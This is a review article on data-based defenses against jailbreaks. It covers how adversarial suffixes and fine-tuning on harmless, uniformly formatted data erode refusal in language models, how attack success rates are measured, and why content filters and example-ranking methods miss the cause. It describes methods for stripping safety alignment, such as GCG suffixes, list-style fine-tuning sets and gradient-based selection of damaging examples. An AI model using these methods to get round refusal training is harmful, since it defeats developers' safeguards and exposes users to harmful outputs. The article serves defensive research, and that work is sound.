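# Data-based defenses against jailbreaks that work through harmless features of text

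## How harmless data and added strings can weaken refusal

A jailbreak makes a language model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with fraud or malware. Data-based defenses try to prevent jailbreaks through the training data, before anyone uses the model. Jailbreaks are harder to prevent when they come from harmless features of the data than when they come from visibly dangerous content, such as instructions for a crime that someone slipped into a dataset. For example, a model that learns a strong enough habit of answering in numbered lists may answer, in list form, a harmful request it used to refuse.

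### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token over a very large body of text, from which it learns harmful knowledge along with other knowledge.

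Models learn to refuse in a later stage of training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes these as the two most common techniques at the time. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still use both, along with preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and feedback from an AI system instead of people.

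Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe refusal as routing. In their account, safety training connects the model's internal representations of harmful content to a refusal, but the harmful knowledge remains in the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset and for a particular purpose. A company might fine-tune a chat model on its own customer conversations, either by downloading the model or through an interface that the vendor provides. Each training example consists of a prompt and a response, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) to make the response more probable given the prompt. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. An example's gradient describes how its loss changes as each weight changes, and training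 moves the weights against the gradient in steps scaled by the learning rate.

All training examples update the same weights, so training on one example also changes how the model responds to others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, give the standard approximation. If the model takes one step with learning rate η on example z, the loss on another example z′ falls by about η · ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩, where g is the gradient of the loss and the brackets denote the inner product. The inner product is large when the two gradients point the same way. A harmless example can therefore make a harmful answer more probable if their gradients are similar, even if the texts are not alike.

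A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and a hidden state is the vector of numbers it holds for one token at one layer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, use the last hidden state because, they argue, it contains everything the model needs to generate its response. Guo and colleagues decoded the hidden states, layer by layer, of models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmless data. The signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and went higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without changing the weights. The models had largely kept their ability to recognize harmful requests, but they failed to refuse because the compliance signal was stronger.

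### A string in the prompt, or a regularity in the data

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that someone adds to the end of a request so that the model answers instead of refusing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which finds such suffixes automatically. It uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

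A suffix that looks like noise may produce an ordinary feature in a model's responses. For example, a certain string might make a model answer any question point by point. This format is a benign feature, meaning a property of responses that is harmless in itself. It is also prompt-independent, because it appears whatever the request says. If it shapes the output more strongly than the request does, it is a dominant feature, and it can override a refusal, which depends on the content of the request.

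Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. When all the responses in a dataset share a format, the model can reduce its loss on every example by learning the format, whatever the prompts ask. The feature is then in the weights, so no one needs to add a string. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal broke down both when they added a suffix derived from harmless structured answers and when they fine-tuned on such answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) offer a competing explanation of GCG, in which the suffix works by capturing the model's attention at the last few tokens before the reply begins and crowding out the harmful request.

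### Ordinary instruction data and the loss of refusal

Researchers found that harmless data can weaken refusal before anyone had explained why. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on datasets commonly used to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images. Fine-tuning made one pass through the data. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories prohibited by the developers' own usage policies, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that received a 5. The values before fine-tuning differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

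| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training on harmless data did less damage than deliberate sabotage. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the same models gave responses with the worst score to 91.8% and 80.0% of the requests. The result for harmless data was still the more surprising one, because the user intends no harm and may never test for it. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting of the earlier safety training and an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not determine which was responsible.

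Both models are now old, and later measurements disagree about the size of the effect. Guo and colleagues report models that went from almost no harmful answers to as many as 85.7% after training on only 100 harmless examples. According to *DataShield* (2026), the full Alpaca dataset caused no obvious drop in safety in Llama 3 but a severe one in Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness scores rose substantially in three Llama and Qwen models after one pass through Dolly, reaching between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues, who worked with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, describe the loss of safety from ordinary harmless data as comparatively modest in their setting, and note that some of these datasets contain examples that content moderation flags. The effect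 clearly still occurs in models newer than those of 2023. Its size depends on the model and the training settings, and experiments on small open models are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

Wang and colleagues also offer a more specific explanation than forgetting. A model sometimes refuses a harmless request because its wording resembles a harmful one. Fine-tuning on a helpful answer to that request trains the model to answer where it used to refuse, as openly harmful data would. In their experiments, this change could carry over to harmful requests that were not in the training data, but only if the change was large and the model could not fit the examples with a superficial rule.

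### What a developer can do with the data

Content filters look for harmful text, but harmless text can also weaken refusal. Qi and colleagues saw early on that better filters would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 openly harmful requests in their fine-tuning data, but a GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score, so a stronger filter could have caught data of that kind. They also wrote ten conversations that trained the model towards unconditional obedience and contained no toxic language. Neither the moderation tools nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them, and after training on them GPT-3.5 Turbo gave responses with the worst score to 87.3% of the harmful requests. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets are even harder to screen, because nobody designed them to weaken safety. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) still write in *Follow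 the Gradient* that standard content filters struggle to catch data that weakens safety, because it looks benign.

One defense is to remove examples using signals other than visible harm, such as their hidden states or gradients. This works only if a minority of examples causes the damage and the developer can find them. He et al. found that some harmless examples do far more harm than others. In Guo et al.'s tests, however, a random subset broke refusal to a similar degree as the subsets whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety. If that holds generally, no filter will help much at such small scales, since the remaining examples will do the same damage.

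Developers can instead add examples or rewrite existing ones, so they don't have to identify which ones weaken refusal. Qi and colleagues tried the simplest version, mixing refusals of harmful requests into Alpaca before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 such examples, the share of responses with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, so the extra 750 brought no further improvement. Before any fine-tuning, the share was 5.5%.

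The remaining option is adversarial training, in which developers run an attack such as GCG against their own model and train it to refuse the resulting prompts. Developers don't need a theory of which data is dangerous, but the training covers only the attacks they thought to generate, unless the protection transfers to others.

### Attack success rate and its pitfalls

Nearly all the evidence about these defenses takes the form of an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered and not refused:

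ASR = requests the judge counts as answered ÷ requests tested

The percentages in the table above are ASRs under a strict rule that counts only the worst score. Each term in the ASR formula depends on a choice the researchers make, so ASRs from different studies cannot be compared directly.

Studies differ most in how they judge whether an attack succeeded. The oldest method, keyword matching, checks a response for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces a widely used list, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" as well as "illegal" and "Hello!". Any response without one of these phrases counts as a successful attack, even if it is gibberish, while a harmful answer that contains the word "illegal" counts as a refusal. Other studies ask a language model to read the response and score it. He et al. applied both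 methods to the same experiment and measured attack success rates of 94.6% with keyword matching and 71.0% with a GPT-3.5 judge.

The gap between the two scoring methods can be much wider than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% when a language model scored the responses using a detailed guide. The researchers read 50 final responses from one target model, and 31 merely translated the request back into English.

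Language-model judges make mistakes too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time. On one dataset, the human labelers marked as failures about a third of the responses that the judge from the JailbreakBench test suite counted as successes. JADES's developers built one of the two datasets, which might favor their judge, but JADES also came first on the other.

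The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If a model answers a given harmful request with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% for p = 1% and K = 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the number 392 from a published comparison in which an attack that varies only the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG was scored on one. Repeated tries can produce harmful responses even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of 50 requests 100 times, and for half of the requests their language-model judge called at least one response harmful.

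Test sets also introduce errors, because some requests labeled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found a set that labeled a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a reasonable answer raised the ASR.

Comparisons within one study that keep the judge and test set fixed are far more reliable than comparisons between studies, but the judge's errors can still distort them. The measured ASR is, on average, TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of these that the judge catches and FPR is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer half of all harmful requests. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each can still produce an ASR of 60% for one and 46% for the other if it errs in different directions. A defense that changes the format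 or style of a model's answers could shift the judge's errors in the same way, and so appear to help or fail regardless of its effect on safety. A low ASR also does not rule out over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score zero.

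## Removing harmful text: screened datasets that still weakened refusal

The simplest data-based defense is to delete harmful text before training. A developer checks every example with a moderation tool, a safety classifier or a language model and trains only on those it doesn't flag. Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this is not enough to stop jailbreaks that work through harmless features. They screened four datasets for harm and fine-tuned five models on each. For three of the datasets, every model answered more than half of the harmful test requests after fine-tuning.

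The researchers screened the data only to ensure it was harmless. They tested no defense and did not train on an unscreened version for comparison. The results are still relevant to screening because all the damage came from examples that had passed it. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but Zhao and colleagues first posted it on 1 October 2024, last revised it that December, and used models from 2023 and 2024.

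Zhao and colleagues proposed that an adversarial suffix can carry a meaningful feature. Their proposal is an alternative to the view, which they attribute to Cherepanova and Zou (2024), that models mishandle strings unlike anything in their training data. Zhao and colleagues ran two experiments on suffixes and a third on fine-tuning.

### A harmless format in the form of a suffix

For the first experiment, the researchers prepared two sets of harmless questions and answers. Every answer in the Poem set is in verse, and every answer in the Structure set is a short numbered list. They fitted a single suffix to each set, so that adding it to any question would make the model answer in that format. Some suffixes were made of ordinary tokens that anyone could type, and others were made of embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before processing them. An embedding suffix need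 not correspond to any text, and only someone with direct access to the model can use it.

The researchers added each suffix to 500 harmless prompts and counted the responses in the intended format. They also added it to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a test set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and had GPT-4-turbo judge whether the model had answered. The table gives the results for the embedding suffixes, using GPT-4-turbo's counts of responses in the intended format.

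| Model | Poem suffix: format appears | Poem suffix: ASR | Structure suffix: format appears | Structure suffix: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 96.4% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 85.4% | 5.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

On Llama 2, the list and verse suffixes imposed their formats about equally well, but the list suffix made the model comply with nearly every harmful request and the verse suffix with almost none. The token suffixes showed the same contrast, with an attack success rate of 67.8% for the list format and 0.0% for verse. A feature can therefore appear in responses regardless of the prompt without removing refusal.

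Both suffixes worked against Mistral and Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues call these models weakly aligned, meaning that their developers trained them less thoroughly to refuse. The study reports no ASR for either model without a suffix, so it is unclear how much the verse suffix contributed to the ASRs of 89.0% and 91.8%.

### Jailbreak suffixes that impose a style

In the second experiment, the researchers did the reverse and fitted suffixes to 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, as in an ordinary jailbreak attack. On Llama 2, their best token suffix reached an attack success rate of 77.8%, close to the 76.7% of the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes, and their best embedding suffix reached 100%. They then added such suffixes to harmless prompts and read the responses.

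Some of the suffixes imposed a recognizable style. One made Llama 2 answer in the form of a BASIC program, so that advice on staying healthy came out as numbered lines of code. Another made it repeat phrases. With both suffixes, GPT-4-turbo found the style in about 54% of responses to harmless prompts and human readers in slightly more than 60%, and the ASR on harmful requests was about 90%. A token suffix that came from the harmful data produced bullet points, much like the suffix fitted to harmless lists. The researchers suspect this is because many harmful answers are step-by-step instructions.

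This evidence is weaker than that of the first experiment. The researchers acknowledge that not every suffix had a visible feature, and they do not report how many they read before finding these. One suffix produced storytelling in only 28.6% of responses to harmless prompts but got the model to comply with 93.5% of harmful requests. If the style alone caused the jailbreaks, it should have appeared far more often. The experiment shows that some jailbreak suffixes induce a style, but it leaves open whether that style is why the model stops refusing.

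### Measuring the pull of the suffix against the pull of the request

To compare the influence of the suffix with that of the request, Zhao and colleagues used the Pearson correlation. They recorded the model's last hidden state in three conditions: for the prompt alone (H_p), for the suffix alone (H_s) and for the two together (H_p+s). Each state is a long list of numbers. The correlation between two such lists X and Y is

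r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) ÷ (σ_X · σ_Y)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together. If H_p+s correlates more strongly with H_s than with H_p, the researchers take the suffix to be the dominant influence on the output.

| Suffix added to a harmful prompt | Correlation with the prompt alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
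|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poem | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG suffix fitted to one prompt | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Repeated phrases | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| BASIC program | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The values for the last two rows come from the plots. The plots' caption has the two labels swapped, but the surrounding text agrees with the plots.

By this measure, the harmless list suffix resembles a GCG suffix much more than it resembles the verse suffix. That fits the attack results on Llama 2, where the prompt had more influence than the verse suffix but less than the list suffix. The two correlations are not shares of influence, because the state for the prompt and the state for the suffix can themselves be similar. For the verse suffix, the correlations add up to about 1.5. A few unusually large values in the states can also dominate a Pearson correlation.

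A more serious limit is that the correlation doesn't show how the suffix outweighs the request, though it is evidence that it does. A suffix that merely captured the model's attention, as Ben-Tov and colleagues propose, would also make H_p+s resemble H_s, even if it carried no meaningful feature.

### Fine-tuning on four screened datasets

In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues put the feature into the training data instead of adding a suffix to the prompt. They used four datasets of 1,000 prompt-response pairs each. Poem and Structure came from the first experiment. Repeat and BASIC paired harmless prompts with answers in the two styles found in the second. GPT-4 screened all four datasets and removed any pair with a harmful prompt or response. As a control, they also used 1,000 random pairs from Alpaca, whose answers share no format.

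In *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models for 2,000 steps each and used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to train three OpenAI models for three passes through the data. The paper lists one of the open models as "Llama3-guard" without explanation. The name resembles Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, but the text refers to the model as Llama 3 and treats it as a chat model. In the first version of the paper, the harmful test requests again came from AdvBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

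| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B | Llama3-guard | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random Alpaca | 20.2% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poem | 14.2% | 12.3% | 0.09% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Structure | 80.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Repeat | 89.0% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| BASIC | 52.3% | 98.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 99.2% |

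In the control, fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data barely weakened the refusals of the two GPT-4o models, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain why they stopped refusing. The same number of harmless pairs in a uniform list format took GPT-4o from 0.5% to 72.7%. On the older models, ordinary data already did some damage, and the list format made it four to eight times as large.

The table's ASR of 0.09% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Poem is almost certainly a misprint. The test set has 520 requests, so the lowest possible ASR above zero is 0.19%. The same responses had an average harmfulness score of 1.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, which requires at least 25 responses with a score above 1. The intended figure may be 9%, written as the proportion 0.09 with a percent sign added.

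Judge errors that vary with the format could also distort these figures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of models that became incoherent after fine-tuning, which made safety verdicts on their answers unreliable. That could happen here too, because some of the training answers were poor even though GPT-4 was also meant to remove low-quality pairs. One sample answer in the Structure set names the capital of France and needlessly adds that it is "a city, not a country". A model trained on such text may stop refusing but give muddled answers, and the ASR would then overstate the practical harm. Judge errors seem much less likely to produce a gap as wide as the one between 0.5% and 72.7%.

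The study reports one figure for each combination of model and dataset, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The order of close values, such as 72.7% and 73.5%, therefore means little.

### Whether GPT's alignment was "completely" gone

In the published paper's abstract, Zhao and colleagues go further than the table, writing that they could "completely eliminate GPT's safety alignment" by fine-tuning on harmless data. The first version's abstract made no such claim, and that version had no results for GPT-4o.

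The claim is nearly true for two of the twelve combinations of an OpenAI model with a styled dataset. GPT-4o refused or failed to answer about 4 of the 520 requests after training on BASIC, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 5 after training on Structure. Two more combinations, both with BASIC, have an ASR above 90%. In five others the ASR is between 70% and 76%, which leaves well over a hundred requests unanswered each time (about 142 for GPT-4o after training on Structure). In the remaining three, all with Poem, the models kept nearly all their refusals.

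"Completely" is also too strong a claim to base on a single test set. AdvBench measures whether a model answers openly harmful requests, but safety training also covers other behavior. It is more accurate to say that harmless data in a uniform style eliminated most refusals in all three OpenAI models, and nearly all refusals in the worst cases.

### Why verse did little

The Poem results suggest that not every uniform style can override refusal, since Poem should otherwise have done about as much damage as Structure. It did less damage than random Alpaca data on Llama 2 and Llama3-guard, and only slightly more on the two GPT-4o models. In the first experiment, the verse suffix made Llama 2 produce verse for 96.4% of harmless prompts, so difficulty imposing verse doesn't explain Poem's weak effect on that model.

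Zhao and colleagues suggest that styles which emerge from harmful data have a stronger link with harmfulness. That would explain Repeat and BASIC, but not Structure, a harmless format the researchers specified themselves. Their remark about bullet points may help explain Structure. If much of the harmful material in a model's training data consists of step-by-step instructions, learning to answer in steps could make it more likely to produce such material, while learning to write verse would not. He, Xia and Henderson offer some independent support, since lists, bullet points and math questions were common among the harmless examples that did the most damage in their tests.

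Another possibility is that a model trained on verse can still refuse in rhyme, while it is harder to fit a refusal into a numbered list of points, facts and procedures. The study includes no test that would separate these explanations, such as training on lists that contain refusals.

The first version of the paper included a fifth dataset, in a storytelling style taken from the jailbreak suffix that imposed its style least reliably. After training on it, the four models then in the study answered between 89.2% and 96.3% of the harmful requests. Stories are as literary as poems, so the damage cannot depend only on whether a format looks like a set of instructions. The answers in the storytelling set may have carried some other pattern from the suffix that produced them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may exist without a style people would recognize.

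The Poem and Structure datasets came from the same kind of prompts, passed the same screen and were equally uniform, so a developer would have had to train and test a model to find out which one was dangerous.

### Why screening the content misses the cause

A content filter classifies each example on its own, by its meaning. It might check whether the text describes a crime, insults a group or helps someone hurt themselves. An answer that names the three primary colors in a numbered list does none of these things, so the filter is right to pass it. A better filter would pass it too, because better filtering helps only when the text itself is harmful, as it was in Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples.

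Zhao and colleagues had already screened their datasets with GPT-4, which can follow meaning and context, unlike a list of forbidden words. They do not report how many pairs GPT-4 removed, but the remaining pairs were still enough to jailbreak all five models. OpenAI's interface also accepted the datasets, since the fine-tuning went through.

More recent results with a different kind of harmless data suggest that content scores can rate the more dangerous of two datasets as safer. Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard over their fine-tuning sets, counting an example as harmful if the classifier flagged either the instruction or the response. It flagged 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca data and 0.0% of a dataset that the researchers had designed to weaken refusal. Llama 3.1 8B had an average harmfulness score of 1.13 out of 5 on AdvBench after training on the Alpaca data, compared with 2.82 after training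 on the designed dataset. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B.

Developers can also use a classifier such as Llama Guard to rank examples instead of passing or failing them, or ask a language model to judge each one. Both methods still depend on what the text of a single example says.

### A property of one example and a property of the whole dataset

If a developer could measure how much each example weakens refusal, instead of judging examples by their content, the natural next step would be to rank them and delete the worst. *DataShield* and Reddy and colleagues both rank and delete examples using signals more refined than content, and both usually delete 20%.

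This procedure requires that a few examples do most of the damage, which is true of some datasets. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that 20 unusual but harmless examples in a set of 2,000 (1%) were enough to raise a model's harmfulness significantly, and that two moderation tools flagged few such examples. Using a ranking to find and remove those 20 examples would eliminate most of the problem.

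The Structure dataset has no such twenty examples, because every answer is a list and the model learns the list format. If a developer deletes the 200 worst of 1,000 answers, the remaining 800 are still all lists. With a fixed number of training steps, the model gets as much practice writing lists as it would have without the filter.

The gradient approximation from the previous section makes this more precise. Write the gradient of training example i as f + rᵢ, where f is the part that all the examples share because they share a format, and rᵢ is the part peculiar to that example. Let g′ be the gradient of a harmful answer. The average reduction in that answer's loss per example, over n examples, is then proportional to

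⟨f, g′⟩ + (1/n) · Σ ⟨rᵢ, g′⟩

A filter that ranks examples individually can change only the second term, by deleting the examples with the largest ⟨rᵢ, g′⟩. The first term is the same for every example, so no choice of examples to delete will reduce it.

How much the filter helps then depends on how large the individual differences are relative to the shared effect. For example, if the shared effect is 1 unit per example and the individual differences are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, deleting the top 20% with a perfect ranking lowers the average remaining difference to about −0.175. The average total effect per example falls from 1 to about 0.825, so more than four fifths of the damage per step remains. For a 20% cut to cancel the shared effect entirely, the standard deviation would have to be nearly three times as large as the shared effect. This calculation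 uses a one-step approximation, and nobody has measured the two terms for these datasets, but it shows why even a perfect ranking can leave most of the damage in place. Whether or not this is the cause, real filters sometimes leave a great deal of damage. *DataShield* reports that Llama 3 had an ASR of 60.00% on one test set after training on filtered Dolly data, against 12.75% for the original model.

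If a shared format can break refusal with only 100 examples, as the harmless data of Guo, Chen and colleagues did, a developer would have to discard over 90% of the Structure set before deletion began to protect refusal. By then, the dataset would be useless for its purpose.

Lowering the share of examples with the feature requires data without it, so it differs from deleting examples. Wang and colleagues mixed safety-degrading examples with ordinary data in sets of 1,000. As the share of safety-degrading examples rose from 10% to 100%, the attack success rate (ASR) on their test rose from 0.11 to 0.94, with most of the increase above 70%. Their examples did not rely on a common format to weaken refusal, so the figures may not carry over. The results do suggest that the mix of data matters, and deleting examples from a dataset in which every example has the feature does not change the mix.

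A developer could instead look for the shared property by comparing the whole dataset with other data or with the model's usual answers. This would easily reveal that every answer in the Structure set is a list, but it would also flag Poem, which did little damage, and many legitimate datasets. A rule against uniform data would forbid much ordinary fine-tuning, because companies often fine-tune a model to get every answer in one house style. Zhao and colleagues mention legal writing as a field with a distinctive style.

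No one appears to have run a later filter on Zhao and colleagues' four datasets or repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the argument about ranking has not been tested directly. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) is the closest to a repetition. In it, Guo, Xu and colleagues trained 16 models on harmless pairs that shared a pattern other than list format or verse. The share of safe responses on AdvBench fell from 99.62% to 43.46% for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B. It fell from 99.62% to 54.04% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers trained on the full Alpaca dataset instead of 1,000 pairs.

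## Ranking examples by their similarity to known harmful ones

In 2024, He and colleagues proposed finding the harmless examples that do the most damage by looking for those that resemble a few openly harmful ones. The method compares the model's hidden states or gradients, so the resemblance need not be visible in the text. Several later filters start from the same idea. To learn which harmless data breaks refusal, the researchers trained only on the worst examples, but they did not test whether deleting those examples protects a model.

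### Comparing hidden states

Their cheaper method is representation matching. For each example, the researchers run the model over the prompt and response and keep the final hidden state of the response's last token. They then compare it with the same hidden state for a harmful example, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ ÷ (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each harmful example, the method selects the harmless examples with the highest similarity.

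The researchers hypothesized that training on examples close to harmful ones in this space would change the model in similar ways. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a hidden state describes how the model processes a text, and training on two texts with similar hidden states can still change the weights differently.

### Comparing gradients

Gradient matching measures the change to the weights directly. It rests on the approximation from the first section, which takes two steps to derive. Let θ be the model's weights and ℓ(z′; θ) its loss on a harmful example z′. If the weights move a short distance to θ′, the loss changes roughly in proportion:

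ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ⟨g(z′), θ′ − θ⟩

One step of training on a harmless example z moves the weights by −η · g(z). Substituting this for θ′ − θ gives

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η · ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

The calculation does not use the topic of the harmless example, so in principle the method can find examples that no content filter would flag.

The researchers made three practical changes. They computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each response, because these usually reveal whether the model is refusing. They scaled the gradients, because the raw ones favored short responses. They averaged the gradients of the harmful examples into a single vector, g_harm, so that each candidate needs only one comparison. Scaling a gradient discards its size, so the score ranks examples by the direction in which they push the model and no longer estimates how far the loss would fall.

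The approximation holds for one small step from the original weights, but in the main experiments the model took 25 steps, each on the average gradient of 20 examples. The researchers found that smaller batches made the selected data more damaging, and they suggest that small batches suit a method that scores examples one at a time. But smaller batches also mean more steps for the same number of passes through the data, which could produce the same result.

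### The second anchor

An anchor set is a small set of known harmful or safe examples that serves as the reference for ranking the others. The harmful anchor set in the main experiments contained only ten requests with harmful answers, all about illegal activities. The researchers took them from the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used. They then built a safe anchor set by pairing the same ten requests with responses that declined to help, and averaged its gradients into g_safe. The two-anchor score of an example z is

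score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

The first term indicates how strongly the example pushes the model towards harmful answers, and the second how strongly it pushes the model towards refusals. Whether a request succeeds depends on the balance between the two, so their difference is a better guide than the first term alone.

Suppose example A scores 0.6 against the harmful anchor and 0.5 against the safe one, while example B scores 0.4 and 0.1. A ranks first on the harmful anchor alone, but subtracting the safe score leaves A with 0.1 and B with 0.3, so B ranks first. A might teach the model something that harmful answers and refusals have in common, such as writing in full sentences. B pushes the model less strongly towards harmful answers but hardly makes refusals more likely.

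### Training on 100 selected examples

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning. The researchers first used keywords to remove malicious prompts, harmful content and safety-training examples from Alpaca and Dolly. They then used each method to select 100 examples from each dataset, fine-tuned the model on each selected set for five passes and tested it on the 520 requests in AdvBench. A GPT-3.5 judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the ASR counts only responses that received a 5. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds. The table gives the average ASR, with the standard deviation in percentage points in parentheses.

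| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 examples from representation matching | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| 100 examples from gradient matching | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Full dataset, one pass | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the same model had an ASR of 65.8%. On Alpaca, harmless examples selected by either method therefore did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. Reddy and colleagues attribute the figure of over 70% to gradient matching, but it comes from representation matching.

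The methods did less well on Dolly. The 100 examples from representation matching did less damage than the full dataset, and the results for gradient matching varied widely between seeds.

The second anchor made a large difference to gradient matching. The next table compares the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked examples. If a ranking works, the first group should do much more damage than the second.

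| Dataset | Anchors | ASR, highest-ranked 100 | ASR, lowest-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With the harmful anchor alone, the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most dangerous, and on Dolly the ranking was almost completely reversed. He and colleagues suspect that factors not captured by similarity to harmful data also raise the ASR. Adding the safe anchor corrected the direction of both rankings.

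The choice of anchors mattered too. When the researchers replaced the illegal-activities anchors with ten hate-speech examples, the ASR for the highest-ranked Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. In a separate test, cutting the harmful anchor set from ten examples to five reduced the ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%. As the researchers stress, ten examples from one category were enough to find data that weakened refusal across many kinds of harmful request, but a developer would not know in advance which ten to choose.

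*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reran the two-anchor selection on the same model with different test requests and a GPT-4 judge. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average harmfulness was 3.52 after fine-tuning on the 100 selected Alpaca examples and 3.40 after those from Dolly, against 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples. The effect held up when another group tested it. The same paper criticizes the dependence on anchors and also selects examples without them, choosing those with an unusually strong influence on their own loss, adjusted for length. These selections scored 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, so similarity to harmful examples is not the only way to find damaging data.

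### A dataset that representation matching ranked backwards

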